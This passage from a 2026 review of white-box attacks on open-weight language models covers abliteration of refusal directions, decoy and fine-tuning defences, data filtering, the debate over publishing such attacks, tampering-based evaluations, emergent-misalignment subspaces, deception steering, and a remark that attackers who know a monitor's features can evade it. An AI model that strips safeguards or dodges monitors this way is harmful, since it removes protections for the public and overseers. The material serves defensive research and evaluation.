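The defences above retrain the model. In *Decoy Direction Optimization* (September 2026), Muhamed, Diab and Smith left the refusal mechanism as it was and tried to make it hard to find. Abliteration finds the direction to erase by comparing average activations for harmful and harmless requests. The defence alters a few little-used neurons so that harmful requests also produce a strong signal in a direction unrelated to refusal. The comparison then picks up mostly this decoy, and the attacker erases it instead of the refusal direction.

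For one direction, the geometry is simple. The cosine similarity between the attacker's estimate and the true refusal direction is

overlap = *s* ÷ √(*s*² + *t*²)

where *s* is the strength of the real refusal signal and *t* the strength of a perpendicular decoy. With invented values of *s* = 5 and *t* = 20, the overlap is 5 ÷ 20.6 ≈ 0.24. Erasing the attacker's estimate would take only about 6% (0.24²) off a signal that lies purely along the refusal direction. Without the decoy, the overlap would be 1 and erasure would remove the whole signal.

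In Llama 3 8B, the decoys lowered the success rate of standard abliteration from 85.1% to 1.8%. They lowered the success rate of an automated removal tool, which tries many edits and keeps the most effective, from 88.7% to 18%. The decoys kept standard abliteration's success rate below 10% in all six model families that Muhamed and colleagues tested. Adding decoys took about two minutes per attempt on one graphics processor, although finding good settings took several attempts. Retraining took 1 to 15 hours per attempt.

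Speed matters because developers release new models so often. But Muhamed and colleagues assume that the attacker never had the model without decoys, which limits the defence's use. A developer can meet this condition by adding decoys before release, but nobody can meet it for Llama 3, whose original weights have been public since 2024. The researchers also assume that the attacker won't fine-tune the model, even though fine-tuning is cheap.

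Young describes a stranger kind of decoy, from Russinovich's *Fool's Gold* (2026). The method assumes attackers will remove the refusals and trains the model to give false answers to most hazardous requests once they have. An attacker who only counts refusals would think the edit had worked.

### Removing the knowledge instead

All of these defences except Russinovich's protect the model's tendency to refuse, so they fail completely if someone removes it. A developer who works on the pretraining data can try to change how the model responds once it no longer refuses.

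*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) compared seven versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, trained with different combinations of four safety measures: keeping only text that a classifier judged safe, rewriting unsafe passages as educational ones, tagging harmful content, and adding examples of refusal. The version with filtered and rewritten text, but no tags or refusal examples, refused the most harmful requests before abliteration but lost many of those refusals afterward. The version with all four measures changed least. A model's refusal rate before abliteration is therefore a poor guide to how much refusal will survive. However, the study used only 50 harmful requests per model and one kind of edit, and the model was very small by current standards.

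O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep knowledge of biological weapons out of models altogether. They removed related text from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filter flagged suspicious documents using a list of keywords. In one version, a small classifier then checked some of the flagged documents so that the researchers could keep the harmless ones. The stricter version discarded every flagged document, a little over 8% of all documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

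They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text they had removed. According to the paper, several hundred training steps or fewer could undo earlier safeguards, while the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles didn't undo the filtering either, though it soon made circuit breaking, a rival defence, ineffective. Circuit breaking scrambles the activations that would lead to a harmful answer, but the knowledge stays in the model. A filtered model has much less hidden knowledge to recover, so an attacker has to teach it the subject.

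An attacker could still, in principle, teach a model the filtered material. The 300 million tokens were less than 0.06% of the 550 billion that each model had trained on, and each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. A determined group could train for far longer if it had enough suitable text. OpenAI's researchers had the same worry about gpt-oss. Larger models learn from fewer examples, so filtering may protect them for less time than it protected these small ones.

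Filtering also can't stop a model from using information supplied in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking helped here, so the two defences complement each other, but no combination withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text. They point out that someone who can look up the passage may not need the model. This is reassuring about simple facts, but a more capable model could explain a difficult passage or combine it with others, and the study's multiple-choice questions didn't test that.

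The method suits specialist knowledge that most users never need. It suits cybersecurity less well, because a model that can write good software has already learned much of what it needs to attack software. It doesn't help against fraud or harassment, which take little specialist knowledge. A developer also has to decide on it before training, because adding it later means retraining the model from scratch.

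### Why one successful test proves little

Muhamed and colleagues tested their decoys and several trained defences against different attacks on the same Llama model. Their results are the clearest evidence that a defence can look strong only because of the attack chosen to test it. The table gives attack success rates, so lower is better for the defender. An adaptive attacker knows about the defence and responds to it. The last column gives the attacker's best result.

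| Defence | Standard abliteration | Automated tool | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 88.7% | not reported |
| Circuit breaking | 1.1% | 24.0% | 75% |
| Latent adversarial training | 6.8% | 82.3% | not reported |
| Yu and colleagues' training | 4.4% | 85.3% | 60% |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 1.3% | 58% |
| Decoys | 1.8% | 18.0% | 65% |

Latent adversarial training searches for changes to a model's activations that make it misbehave, and trains the model to resist them. RepBend changes how the model represents harmful text. The 65% figure for decoys comes from a version with more varied decoys than the version in the other two columns.

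Standard abliteration succeeds 4.4% of the time against Yu and colleagues' training and 4.8% against RepBend. The automated tool succeeds 85.3% of the time against Yu and colleagues' training, nearly as often as against no defence, but only 1.3% of the time against RepBend. An attacker who adapts can still get past RepBend more than half the time. Attackers can try everything and keep what works, so the highest number in each row matters most. That number is at least 58% for every defence with results in all three columns.

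The comparison may be unfair to Yu and colleagues. The version that Muhamed and colleagues tested answered only 60.4% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, while Yu and colleagues reported 97.6% on a similar test, so the two groups may not have tested equivalent models. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* leaves this defence out of its comparison, citing difficulty in reliably reproducing the published results.

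Defences against fine-tuning have the same problem, as they can leave models almost fully open to other ways of changing the weights. In a 2026 study cited in Young's review, Kuo, Smith and Yadav tried a form of abliteration on models hardened against harmful fine-tuning. In the best of many attempts, the attack succeeded between 79% and 98% of the time, compared with 99% on an undefended model.

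A safeguard that resists one attack can fail against another of the same kind. Qi, Wei and colleagues examined claims of durability in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). According to Young's summary, they found that small changes in an attack's setup can reverse the conclusion that a safeguard is durable. O'Brien and colleagues report that this paper and a later study found one prominent fine-tuning defence to be weak against attack and damaging to the model's fluency and other abilities.

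Researchers develop a defence by testing it repeatedly against some attack and keeping the changes that help, so the defence comes to fit that attack, including details that a real attacker has no reason to copy. Researchers also have less incentive to improve an attack that their own defence has just survived. A failed attack may therefore mean that the safeguard is strong or that the attack was weak. For example, Agnihotri and colleagues found that abliteration had no effect on refusals in a Qwen3 model, but a different procedure used by Muhamed and colleagues succeeded 90.7% of the time on Qwen3 8B without any added defence.

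Attack success can also be low because the model is damaged. The version with latent adversarial training in the table answered only 20.8% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, so it resisted harmful requests partly by refusing most requests that resembled them. At one stage of the adaptive attack, the conversation quality of Yu and colleagues' model collapsed, and broken answers rarely count as harmful. Even if a developer wants tampering to break the model, a collapse after one clumsy edit doesn't show that a more careful edit would also break it.

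### Are newer models harder to strip?

Developers may have improved tamper resistance without announcing it. The programmer behind one recent removal method claims that they have, at least in effect, because older direction-based methods increasingly fail on new models. Young tested this claim on five pairs of models, each an older and a newer release from the same family.

The study edited every model with three or four direction-based methods and with the recent method, which searches for a change to the weights instead of erasing an estimated direction. Each search had the same number of trials and the same limit on how much it could change the model's ordinary answers. A classifier then judged how many of 972 harmful requests the edited model still refused. The middle columns give the newer model's refusal rate minus the older model's, in percentage points, and the last column gives the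 lowest refusal rate any method achieved on each model.

| Older and newer model | Before editing | After direction-based removal | After the recent method | Lowest refusal left, older and newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, Qwen3.8 27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 | 3.9%, 14.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B, Gemma 4 31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 | 26.6%, 0.6% |
| OLMo 2 32B, Olmo 3.1 32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 | 3.6%, 10.8% |
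| Mistral Small 2409, Mistral Small 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 | 3.7%, 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3.5 4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 | 4.7%, 18.0% |

After direction-based removal, refusal in the newer models ranged from 1 point lower to 37 points higher than in the older ones, with no uniform trend. Some of the increases have little to do with resistance, because three of the newer models already refused more before editing. The newer Mistral model started almost 18 points above its predecessor and finished about level with it, so the edits removed more refusal from the newer model.

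The OLMo pair fits the programmer's claim best. Both models refused about equally often at first, and the newer one kept far more refusal after direction-based removal. More varied refusals in its training data might explain this, as Labunets's work would suggest, but Young didn't measure that. The newer model's resistance made little difference to an attacker, since the recent method left it refusing only 10.8% of the requests. Under the most effective method for each model, none of the five newer models refused more than 18%.

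Even 18% is probably too optimistic. Young also tested some altered models that other people had already published. One version of Qwen3.8 27B refused 1.4% of the requests, compared with 14.0% for the study's best version, and one version of Olmo 3.1 refused 0.7%, compared with 10.8%. Both published versions kept nearly all of their general ability. The study measured how much refusal survives a fixed amount of effort, and real attackers can put in more.

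Chance could also explain many of the differences. Young ran each edit only once on the larger models. Repeating the edits on the two small Qwen models typically changed the refusal rate by about 9 points and once by 25. The 14.2-point increase after the recent method disappeared in the repeat. Only the OLMo increase was larger than this run-to-run variation under both of Young's estimates of it.

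Gemma's small increase after direction-based removal came entirely from 200 requests for malicious code that Young had compiled. On the public benchmarks, the newer Gemma model kept 6.8 points less refusal than the older one. The paired models also differ in size, design and training, so a difference between them can't be credited to safety training alone. No person checked the classifier's labels, which may be unreliable because edited models often mix disclaimers with real answers.

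Young therefore recommends testing each model with more than one kind of removal, repeating every search, and using requests from several sources. On a single processor, the median search took 18 minutes for a direction-based method and 81 minutes for the recent one. A company that can afford to train such a model can easily afford these tests before releasing it.

### Did the published attacks lead to the defences?

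The defences that protect refusal build directly on the research behind the attacks. Yu and colleagues published three months after the full refusal-direction paper, and their training uses its calculation at every stage. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* finds its directions with the optimisation method that Wollschläger and colleagues had published. Muhamed and colleagues designed their decoys to mislead the comparison of averages that abliteration relies on. Standard abliteration succeeded 1.8% of the time against these decoys and 72.3% of the time against random ones, so the defence depended on knowing how the attack worked.

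The published finding of a refusal direction greatly improved the defence against abliteration. Without the paper, developers might still have arrived at something similar, such as latent adversarial training, which trains a model under disturbances to its activations and doesn't require knowing that a refusal direction exists. When Yu and colleagues tested it on Llama 3 8B, it reduced abliteration's success rate only from 53.3% to 45.0%, while their own method reduced it to 10.4%. Neither method helped much against the automated tool in the later test.

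Telling only the developers about the finding would probably have led to less work on defenses. Yu and colleagues had connections to Meta, but the decoys came from Carnegie Mellon University and the fail-closed training from Oregon State University, and neither group would have been an obvious choice for a private warning. Both groups needed the finding and the method, which takes a few lines of algebra, but not a finished uncensored model.

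The public removal tool is a harder case because it contributed to the surge in uncensored models after November 2025, but also revealed that a defence with a 4.4% failure rate on the standard test could fail 85.3% of the time. Researchers could have built their own tool for that purpose and shared it only with each other, but only if they had known they needed one.

Data filtering owes less to any particular attack. O'Brien and colleagues were responding to a long series of studies in which fine-tuning restored knowledge that developers had tried to suppress. That general result was enough to persuade them that the knowledge itself had to be kept out of the model.

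Publication led to defences, but attackers have benefited from it sooner. Abliteration worked immediately on models that were already public, whereas a defence protects only future models whose developers use it. Developers do not seem to have widely adopted the defences against abliteration, since the newer models in Young's comparison did not consistently resist direction-based removal.

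## Do white-box attacks reveal weakness or create it?

When researchers publish a way to strip a model of its refusals, they usually point out that the weakness was already there. Critics reply that few people could exploit it before the paper came out. The researchers' argument is about the safeguard:

1. A developer fixes a model's weights before releasing them, so a safeguard that a small edit can remove is fragile from the day of release.
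2. Publishing the edit doesn't change the weights.
3. Anyone who downloads the weights can look for the same edit.

On the view that white-box attacks reveal existing weaknesses, publishing an attack only makes the weakness known, and a safeguard that depends on attackers' ignorance was never really a safeguard. Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography similarly holds that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An open-weight model has no key to keep secret, so it is in a worse position than a cipher.

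The critics' argument is about people:

1. A weakness does harm only when somebody uses it.
2. How many people can use it depends on the skill, money and data required.
3. A published method lowers at least one of these requirements.

On this view publication increases the number of people who can do harm, although the weights are the same as before.

These conclusions are compatible. The two sides disagree because each relies on a further premise that it tends to leave unstated. Those who consider publication harmless assume that the people who misuse the method could have got the same result without it, while those who consider it harmful assume that the extra users do damage they couldn't otherwise have done. Both are claims about what happened, and the refusal-direction paper is a good case for testing them.

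### What the ethics statement concedes

Arditi and colleagues twice defended their decision to publish, more cautiously the second time. In their April 2024 forum post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, they wrote that they didn't see disclosure as "introducing new risk". In the ethics statement of the June paper, they acknowledged that the method "marginally lowers the bar" for jailbreaking open-weight models. They estimated that it costs less than $5 of computing for a 70-billion-parameter model, but concluded that it does not substantially alter the risk of releasing weights openly.

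The claim that the bar fell only marginally holds up well if the bar is the ability to remove refusals at all. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned models, which took about ten minutes and removed refusals at least as well as their new method. But the fine-tuning needed examples of harmful answers, which somebody has to write or find, while the new method needed none.

That difference seems to have mattered to people who make uncensored models. In the survey by 10a Labs, those who fine-tuned on data with the refusals filtered out published an average of 2.1 models each. Users of an interpretability software library averaged 3.5, and users of the one-command tool released in November 2025 averaged 4.6. About 49% of the tool's users published only one model, compared with 69% to 75% of those who fine-tuned, even though the tool was available for less than five months of the 26-month survey.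 People who fine-tune may put more work into each model, so these figures don't measure skill directly, but they suggest that "marginally" understates how much easier the work became.

The $5 figure is probably accurate, but it is a poor measure of risk because fine-tuning was already cheap and most users download a model that someone else has altered. Hobbyists would have had little reason to prefer the new method if computing costs had been the main obstacle.

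The method hardly changed the worst that a skilled attacker could do with an open-weight model, since the attacker could already fine-tune it. Lin and colleagues found that criminals also had models that never refused in the first place. But the later growth in uncensored models suggests that the method helped increase the number of people who could make or obtain a capable model without refusals.

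The forum post's other defence, that the base versions of the models were already public, is weaker than it looks. A base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, while an edited chat model keeps its assistant training and loses only the refusals. The defence also doesn't apply when a developer releases only the chat version.

The ethics statement says the misuse risk from the models of the time may be low, but warns that it could soon become significant. Its conclusion about open release is therefore a judgement about 2024. The same edit now works on models such as GLM-5.3, which can build a complete cyber exploit, so a marginal reduction in difficulty can matter more than it did then.

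### How much did others already know?

Publishing the refusal direction made less difference if other researchers were about to find it. The forum post's account of earlier work suggests that several were close. In 2023 Zou and colleagues found directions that distinguished harmful from harmless requests, and used them to make a model refuse more jailbreaks. Panickssery and colleagues found a direction that changed a model's multiple-choice answers about refusing, but did not stop the model from refusing in free-form answers.

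One commenter alleged that the post duplicated work by Zou and colleagues. Arditi disputed this, but apologised for omitting a related-work section and added one. A public code notebook from the earlier project, which Arditi hadn't known about, also came up in the discussion. It showed how to bypass refusal for one prompt on one model. Arditi's team had tried a similar approach, subtracting the direction instead of erasing it, but couldn't consistently bypass refusals while keeping the model coherent.

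So no dependable method was public, although its components were. An earlier experiment by Arditi's team also shows that the weakness wasn't obvious even with full access to the weights. The team had found a set of attention heads in a small Llama 2 model that was enough to cause refusal. When they disabled those heads, the model still refused strongly, because other parts of the network could trigger refusal too. Somebody else would probably have found the refusal direction before long, given how many people were working with the same tools. We can only guess how long that would have taken, and a two-year delay would have mattered more than a two-month one.

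### Is refusal fragile by other measures?

One successful attack could reflect a peculiarity of the method. Evidence from a different kind of measurement would make it more likely that the weakness belongs to the model. Two months before the forum post, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for the individual weights on which refusal depends. They estimated the importance of each weight *w* as

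importance = |*w* × slope|

where the slope is how quickly the model's loss changes as the weight changes. The product approximates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. A weight of 0.5 with a slope of 0.2, for example, scores 0.1. The researchers scored every weight once on refusals of harmful requests and once on answers to ordinary requests. They then selected the weights that were important for refusing but not for answering.

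In a small Llama 2 chat model, these safety-critical weights made up about 3% of the total. Removing them raised the attack success rate from 0 to more than 90%, while average accuracy on six standard tests, originally 58%, stayed above 50%. Removing the weights that scored highest for refusal instead, regardless of what else they did, lowered accuracy to about 35%. Many of the weights involved in refusal evidently have other uses, and only a small share are specific to it.

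A second method removed components of the weight matrices instead of single weights, and one edit reached a 71% attack success rate with accuracy still at 58%. Together, these results make it unlikely that refusal looks fragile only because of how Arditi and colleagues computed their direction. The evidence is limited because Wei and colleagues tested only Llama 2 models, a family that the refusal-direction study also used, and counted any reply without a recognisable refusal phrase as a success.

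Freezing the weights that matter most for safety did not reliably protect a model during fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues froze up to 67% of the model's weights, in order of their importance for safety, and fine-tuned the rest on harmless instructions. Freezing reduced the attack success rate from 53% to 23% with the smallest set of examples, but only from 94% to 89% with the largest. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning may create new pathways around the original safety mechanism. If so, some white-box attacks add something new to the weights, unlike abliteration, which only removes something.

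In their impact statement, Wei and colleagues defended publication on much the same grounds as the refusal-direction team, arguing that a base model without guardrails was already available, fine-tuning was already cheap, and exposing the weakness would encourage stronger safeguards. But the two papers seem to have had very different practical effects. 10a Labs' list of techniques that people use to make uncensored models includes abliteration, fine-tuning and model merging, but not removing safety-critical weights.

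The comparison favours the critics' argument. Both papers exposed fragile refusals and described a way to remove them, but hobbyists widely adopted only one of the methods. That method, the refusal direction, was simpler to use, did less damage to the model, and came with a working demonstration. The evidence is only suggestive, since some models in the survey have no recorded technique and the comparison covers only two papers.

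### What tampering shows about an unaltered model

White-box attacks might also reveal weaknesses that people can exploit without touching the weights. This matters for closed models, whose developers could use such attacks privately to find out what users might eventually manage with a prompt. Testing with prompts alone has an unavoidable limit:

success of the best prompt found ≤ success of the best prompt that exists

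The right-hand side remains unknown no matter how many prompts an evaluator tries. An attack on the weights or activations might give a more cautious estimate of it.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested this idea on 65 versions of Llama 3 8B. Each had gone through one of eight kinds of unlearning meant to suppress hazardous knowledge of biology. The researchers attacked every version with five methods that changed only the prompt and six that altered the weights or activations, then measured how many multiple-choice questions on the suppressed subject it got right. Guessing would give about 25%. The results for the original model and three of the unlearning methods were:

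| Version | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

An evaluator who used only prompts would conclude that circuit breaking had removed nearly all of the knowledge, but tampering brought most of it back. TAR, a method designed to resist tampering, held up much better, but the model could barely hold a conversation.

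Although some of the training text in the fine-tuning attacks came from biology papers, accuracy recovered so quickly that the attacks probably uncovered what the models already knew instead of teaching them biology. No attack used more than 16 training steps, and a single step raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight unlearning methods. The models in *Deep Ignorance*, which had never seen most of the hazardous material, resisted up to 10,000 steps, so slow recovery suggests that the attacker is teaching the model something new.

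Tampering gave a fairly reliable upper estimate of what prompt attacks could do. The better of two kinds of fine-tuning attack matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. For a stricter test, team members from the UK AI Security Institute used a prompt attack that they had kept secret from their co-authors. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models but fell short on the other five, so the estimate can sometimes be too low.

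A high ceiling alone doesn't show that the unaltered model has the same weakness, because strong enough tampering can break any model. Correlation is better evidence because it shows whether the models most vulnerable to tampering are also the most vulnerable to prompts. Che and colleagues found such correlations for small disturbances to the activations, for pruning (removing the least important weights) and for fine-tuning on harmless text. The correlations with the institute's private attack were weaker, but pruning and harmless fine-tuning still had some predictive value. When the researchers used four attacks as predictors, adding tampering results to prompt results raised the correlation between the predicted and actual results of the worst prompt attack from 0.77 to 0.83.

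Nearly all of these 65 models were snapshots from eight training runs, and every one began as the same Llama model, so they are far from 65 independent cases. When Che and colleagues repeated the experiment with jailbreaks on nine safety-trained models, fine-tuning again tended to beat prompts, but there were too few models to establish a reliable correlation between the two. Tampering did correlate well with one private attack that spread its requests over several turns of conversation. There is therefore less evidence that tampering predicts how well prompt attacks will work than that it gives an upper estimate, and neither has been established for models of a very different size or design.

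Defenders have a reason to want attack methods published, because developers need them to test whether their models resist tampering. *TamperBench* (2026) collects tampering attacks and defences in one framework and measures how harmful an altered model becomes and how capable it remains. It also covers fine-tuning for harmless purposes, which can remove safeguards by accident. A developer that keeps its model's weights private gains the most from these tests, because it can still fix the model after seeing the results.

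### When a known weakness becomes a practical risk

A result can reveal a weakness and also create a risk. Llama 3's refusals were already easy to remove before the refusal-direction paper, but few people had a simple way of doing it. The one-command tool didn't change existing models' weights or what researchers knew about refusal, but output rose sharply after its release. The method had been public for about a year and a half by then, so the practical risk depended heavily on how easy the method was to use.

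Making an attack easier increases the risk only if difficulty was holding people back. Of the applications 10a Labs found, 30% use a single family of uncensored models, mainly because a popular registry offers it by default. Their developers may never have considered altering a model themselves. For the largest models, hardware is a bigger obstacle. *Guardrails Under Test*, an August 2026 commentary on terrorist misuse of AI, points out that nobody can run a model with 2.8 trillion parameters on an ordinary home computer. That protection disappears if somebody hosts a version stripped of its safeguards and sells access to it.

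The commentary also gives a reason why ease of use matters. It accepts the sceptics' view that terrorists prefer technology that is cheap, simple and easy to adapt, but argues that a stripped model on private hardware fits this description. No company can log its use or withdraw access. In Tech Against Terrorism's pilot test of 27 models, two stripped models complied with 89% and 100% of requests related to terrorism. But lying also worked fairly often, with compliance across all 27 models rising from 17% to 42% when the same request came with a research purpose instead of a harmful one. An ordinary model can therefore provide some of what a stripped one does, even on a single attempt.

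To decide between the two positions, researchers would have to know what users of a published method would have done without it. They could ask people who make abliterated models whether they had fine-tuned models before, or would have learned to. They could also compare misuse after papers that only describe a weakness with misuse after papers that include a working tool, using models of similar ability. If misuse rises by about the same amount in both cases, the finding itself matters most. If it rises mainly after papers that include tools, publishing findings without tools would avoid much of the risk.

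Neither comparison would show whether the extra users did any harm. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant, linked to more than 70 deaths. That count isn't limited to models with their refusals removed, so it can't show what the removal contributed. To measure that, investigators would have to record which model an attacker used, whether and how its refusals had been removed, and whether an unaltered model would have given the same help.

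## Are interpretability tools dual-use by nature?

The simplest white-box attack on refusal came out of interpretability research, so other tools for understanding models might also serve attackers. Barez and colleagues call the field's techniques "inherently dual-use". One argument for this view is that strengthening a behaviour requires finding something that causes it, and anyone who has found the cause can weaken the behaviour by reversing the intervention. For example, adding the refusal direction makes a model refuse, and erasing it stops the refusals.

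Suppose *B*(*x*) measures how strongly a behaviour appears when the model's activation is *x*, and *v* is a direction that affects it. For a small push of size *a*,

*B*(*x* + *a* *v*) ≈ *B*(*x*) + *a* × slope

where the slope is the rate at which the behaviour changes along *v*. If a positive *a* makes a model more honest, a negative *a* of the same size makes it less honest by about the same amount. If the slope is zero, small pushes along the direction are useless to both sides. The mathematics guarantees this symmetry only for small pushes, because the slope can change further along.

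### One subspace, tested in both directions

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, July 2026) tested both halves of the argument on emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow narrow bad training. Before any bad training, Nadaf had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model read the same answers twice, once with an instruction that described their writer as reckless and once with an instruction that described the writer as careful. Because only the instruction changed, the difference in activations reflected what the model had been told about the writer.

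These differences defined a subspace, meaning a few directions and all their mixtures. At each of three layers, it had at most four dimensions out of 5,120. Nadaf found similar subspaces for medicine, finance, sport and code. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average overlap was 0.513, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice. After ordinary fine-tuning, 27.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. When Nadaf erased the subspace from the activations throughout training, the rate was 0.0%, across 2,100 answers from three training runs. Nadaf switched off the erasure for the test, so the result reflects what the weights had learned.

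Nadaf also added a vector from the subspace to the original model, which had received no bad training. As the vector's strength increased, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and finally 45.4%, while at least 98% of answers stayed coherent. Increasing the strength further made the model incoherent.

Adding the subspace was easier than removing it, because adding it worked on a finished model while erasing it worked fully only during training. When Nadaf erased the subspace from a model that was already misaligned, only 36% of the misalignment went away. Three attempts to edit it out of the weights also failed. An attacker can therefore make a hostile model from the published version, but a defender has to act before the model becomes misaligned.

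The prevention may also have blocked too much. The fine-tuned model gave the bad advice it had learned in 90.2% of its answers on that subject, and erasing the subspace reduced this to zero. That is harmless in itself, but the erasure may have left the model unable to take on any flawed character, which a novelist might want it to do. Nadaf couldn't separate the two explanations, and all the results come from one model.

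### What the random subspace rules out

Nadaf tested whether erasing any four dimensions would prevent the misalignment. It might have, because a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so concepts share directions and erasing almost any direction destroys some information. Nadaf repeated the training while erasing a random four-dimensional subspace at the same layers, and the misalignment rate was 27.5%, almost the same as with no erasure. Adding a random vector of matching length to the original model produced no misalignment at any dose.

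The random-subspace control for erasure rules out the number of deleted dimensions as the explanation, but erasing four other dimensions that the model uses heavily might also have prevented misalignment. On average, a random subspace with *k* of a model's *d* dimensions contains *k*/*d* of an activation's squared length, which here is 4 ÷ 5,120, or about 0.08%. The persona subspace contained much more. Nadaf also drew only one random subspace, although the training was repeated three times.

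The persona subspace overlapped considerably with a direction associated with the model's ordinary role as an assistant, so erasing the subspace might have worked by disrupting that role. In a further test, Nadaf removed the overlap and erased only the rest of the subspace, and the misalignment rate was still 0.0%.

### When reversing the sign backfires

Erasing a direction differs from subtracting it. If an activation has a component of 3 units along a direction, erasure sets that component to 0. Subtracting a fixed 5 units would instead change it to −2, and would change a component of 0 to −5.

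In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on bad medical advice while pushing its activations away from a misalignment direction. This raised the misalignment rate from about 24% to about 50%, so a defender who expected the push to help would have made the model worse. The increase appeared in three training runs, and using random directions instead didn't raise the rate. According to Nadaf, Drake and Eberstadt attribute the increase to compensation, in which the push drives the activation below zero and training works against the push. The compensation presumably remains in the weights once the push stops. When they instead erased the direction from a model that was already misaligned, the rate fell from 21% to 10%.

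Reversal can also fail in a finished model. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports what happened when researchers pushed a model away from four directions associated with deception. Two came from cases where the model had been told to deceive, and two from cases where it deceived spontaneously. An AI judge scored how much the model then fabricated, and lower scores are better:

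| Source of the direction | No push | Small push | Medium push | Large push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception, from the prompt | 6.2 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Instructed deception, from the response | 6.2 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 10.9 |
| Spontaneous deception, from the prompt | 6.2 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 9.1 |
| Spontaneous deception, from the response | 6.2 | 2.3 | 20.4 | 35.8 |
| Six random directions | 6.2 | 4.5–7.0 | 4.1–10.5 | 3.1–11.8 |

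A small push away from any of the four directions reduced fabrication by more than any random direction did, as the symmetry argument predicts. A large push away from the last direction made fabrication almost six times worse, but coherence also fell from 100 to 80, so general damage to the model may explain part of the increase. The scores of 9.1 and 10.9 are within the range for random directions, so they may reflect only the size of the push.

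### Reading a signal and changing it

The symmetry argument concerns directions that cause a behaviour. Interpretability researchers often look for directions that detect a behaviour, which can be different from the ones that cause it. A probe separates two groups best when it relies on features that vary little within each group, even if the groups differ more in some other feature.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that true and false statements differ on average by 4 units in one coordinate and by 1 unit in another. Within each group, the first coordinate has a variance of 16 and the second a variance of 1. If the coordinates vary independently, the best linear probe weights each one by

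weight = difference between the averages ÷ variance within each group

The weights are 4 ÷ 16 = 0.25 and 1 ÷ 1 = 1. The probe weights the second coordinate four times as heavily as the first, although the averages differ mostly in the first. Its direction is about 62° from the difference of averages, (4, 1).

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between these two extremes on three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared how well each direction detected truthfulness or positive sentiment with how well it changed the model's behaviour, while holding side effects on unrelated text constant. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the results fitted their prediction that the best steering direction is either the difference of averages or closer to it than the best probing direction is.

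The gap between detecting a behaviour and controlling it can be much wider. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked a small Gemma model about real and invented places. A probe separated the two perfectly. But when the researchers added the difference between the average activations for the two groups to the model's activations, it made up more answers about invented places instead of admitting ignorance. A single direction did both detect and switch off a simpler behaviour, wrapping output in formatting marks.

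Researchers often express the gap between detecting and steering as an angle. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) found that directions for detecting values were almost perpendicular to those for steering them, with cosine similarities of 0.01 to 0.09. But the angle alone doesn't show whether a direction used for detection could also steer. Galeone and colleagues found that many different directions can detect the same thing, and that the angle didn't distinguish behaviours they could steer from those they couldn't.

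A paper about detection may therefore give an attacker less than a paper about steering, but this offers little protection. The labelled examples used to train a probe are also enough to compute a difference of averages, and anyone with the weights can test whether that difference steers the model. Probes can also be misused without steering. Barez and colleagues warn that attackers who know which features a monitor uses may write inputs that don't activate them.

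### Steering a model towards honesty

The most developed defensive use of steering in 2026 is to make models more honest. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) collected 50 scenarios in which a model had made a mistake and a user asked about it. The model answered each one both honestly and dishonestly, and the researchers trained a probe on the activations to find a direction, *v̂*. This direction was close to the difference between the average activations for honest and dishonest answers, so it could be used both to detect dishonesty and to correct it.

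Steering every token by the same amount damaged the model's general abilities. Herbster and colleagues therefore changed only tokens that seemed dishonest:

*x*′ = *x* + (*s* − *ρ*) *v̂* if *ρ* < *m*, and *x*′ = *x* otherwise

Here *ρ* is how far the activation extends along *v̂*, *m* is the boundary between dishonest and honest values, and *s* is a typical honest value or somewhat higher. If *m* is 2 and *s* is 5, a token with *ρ* = 1 moves to 5, and a token with *ρ* = 3 stays the same.

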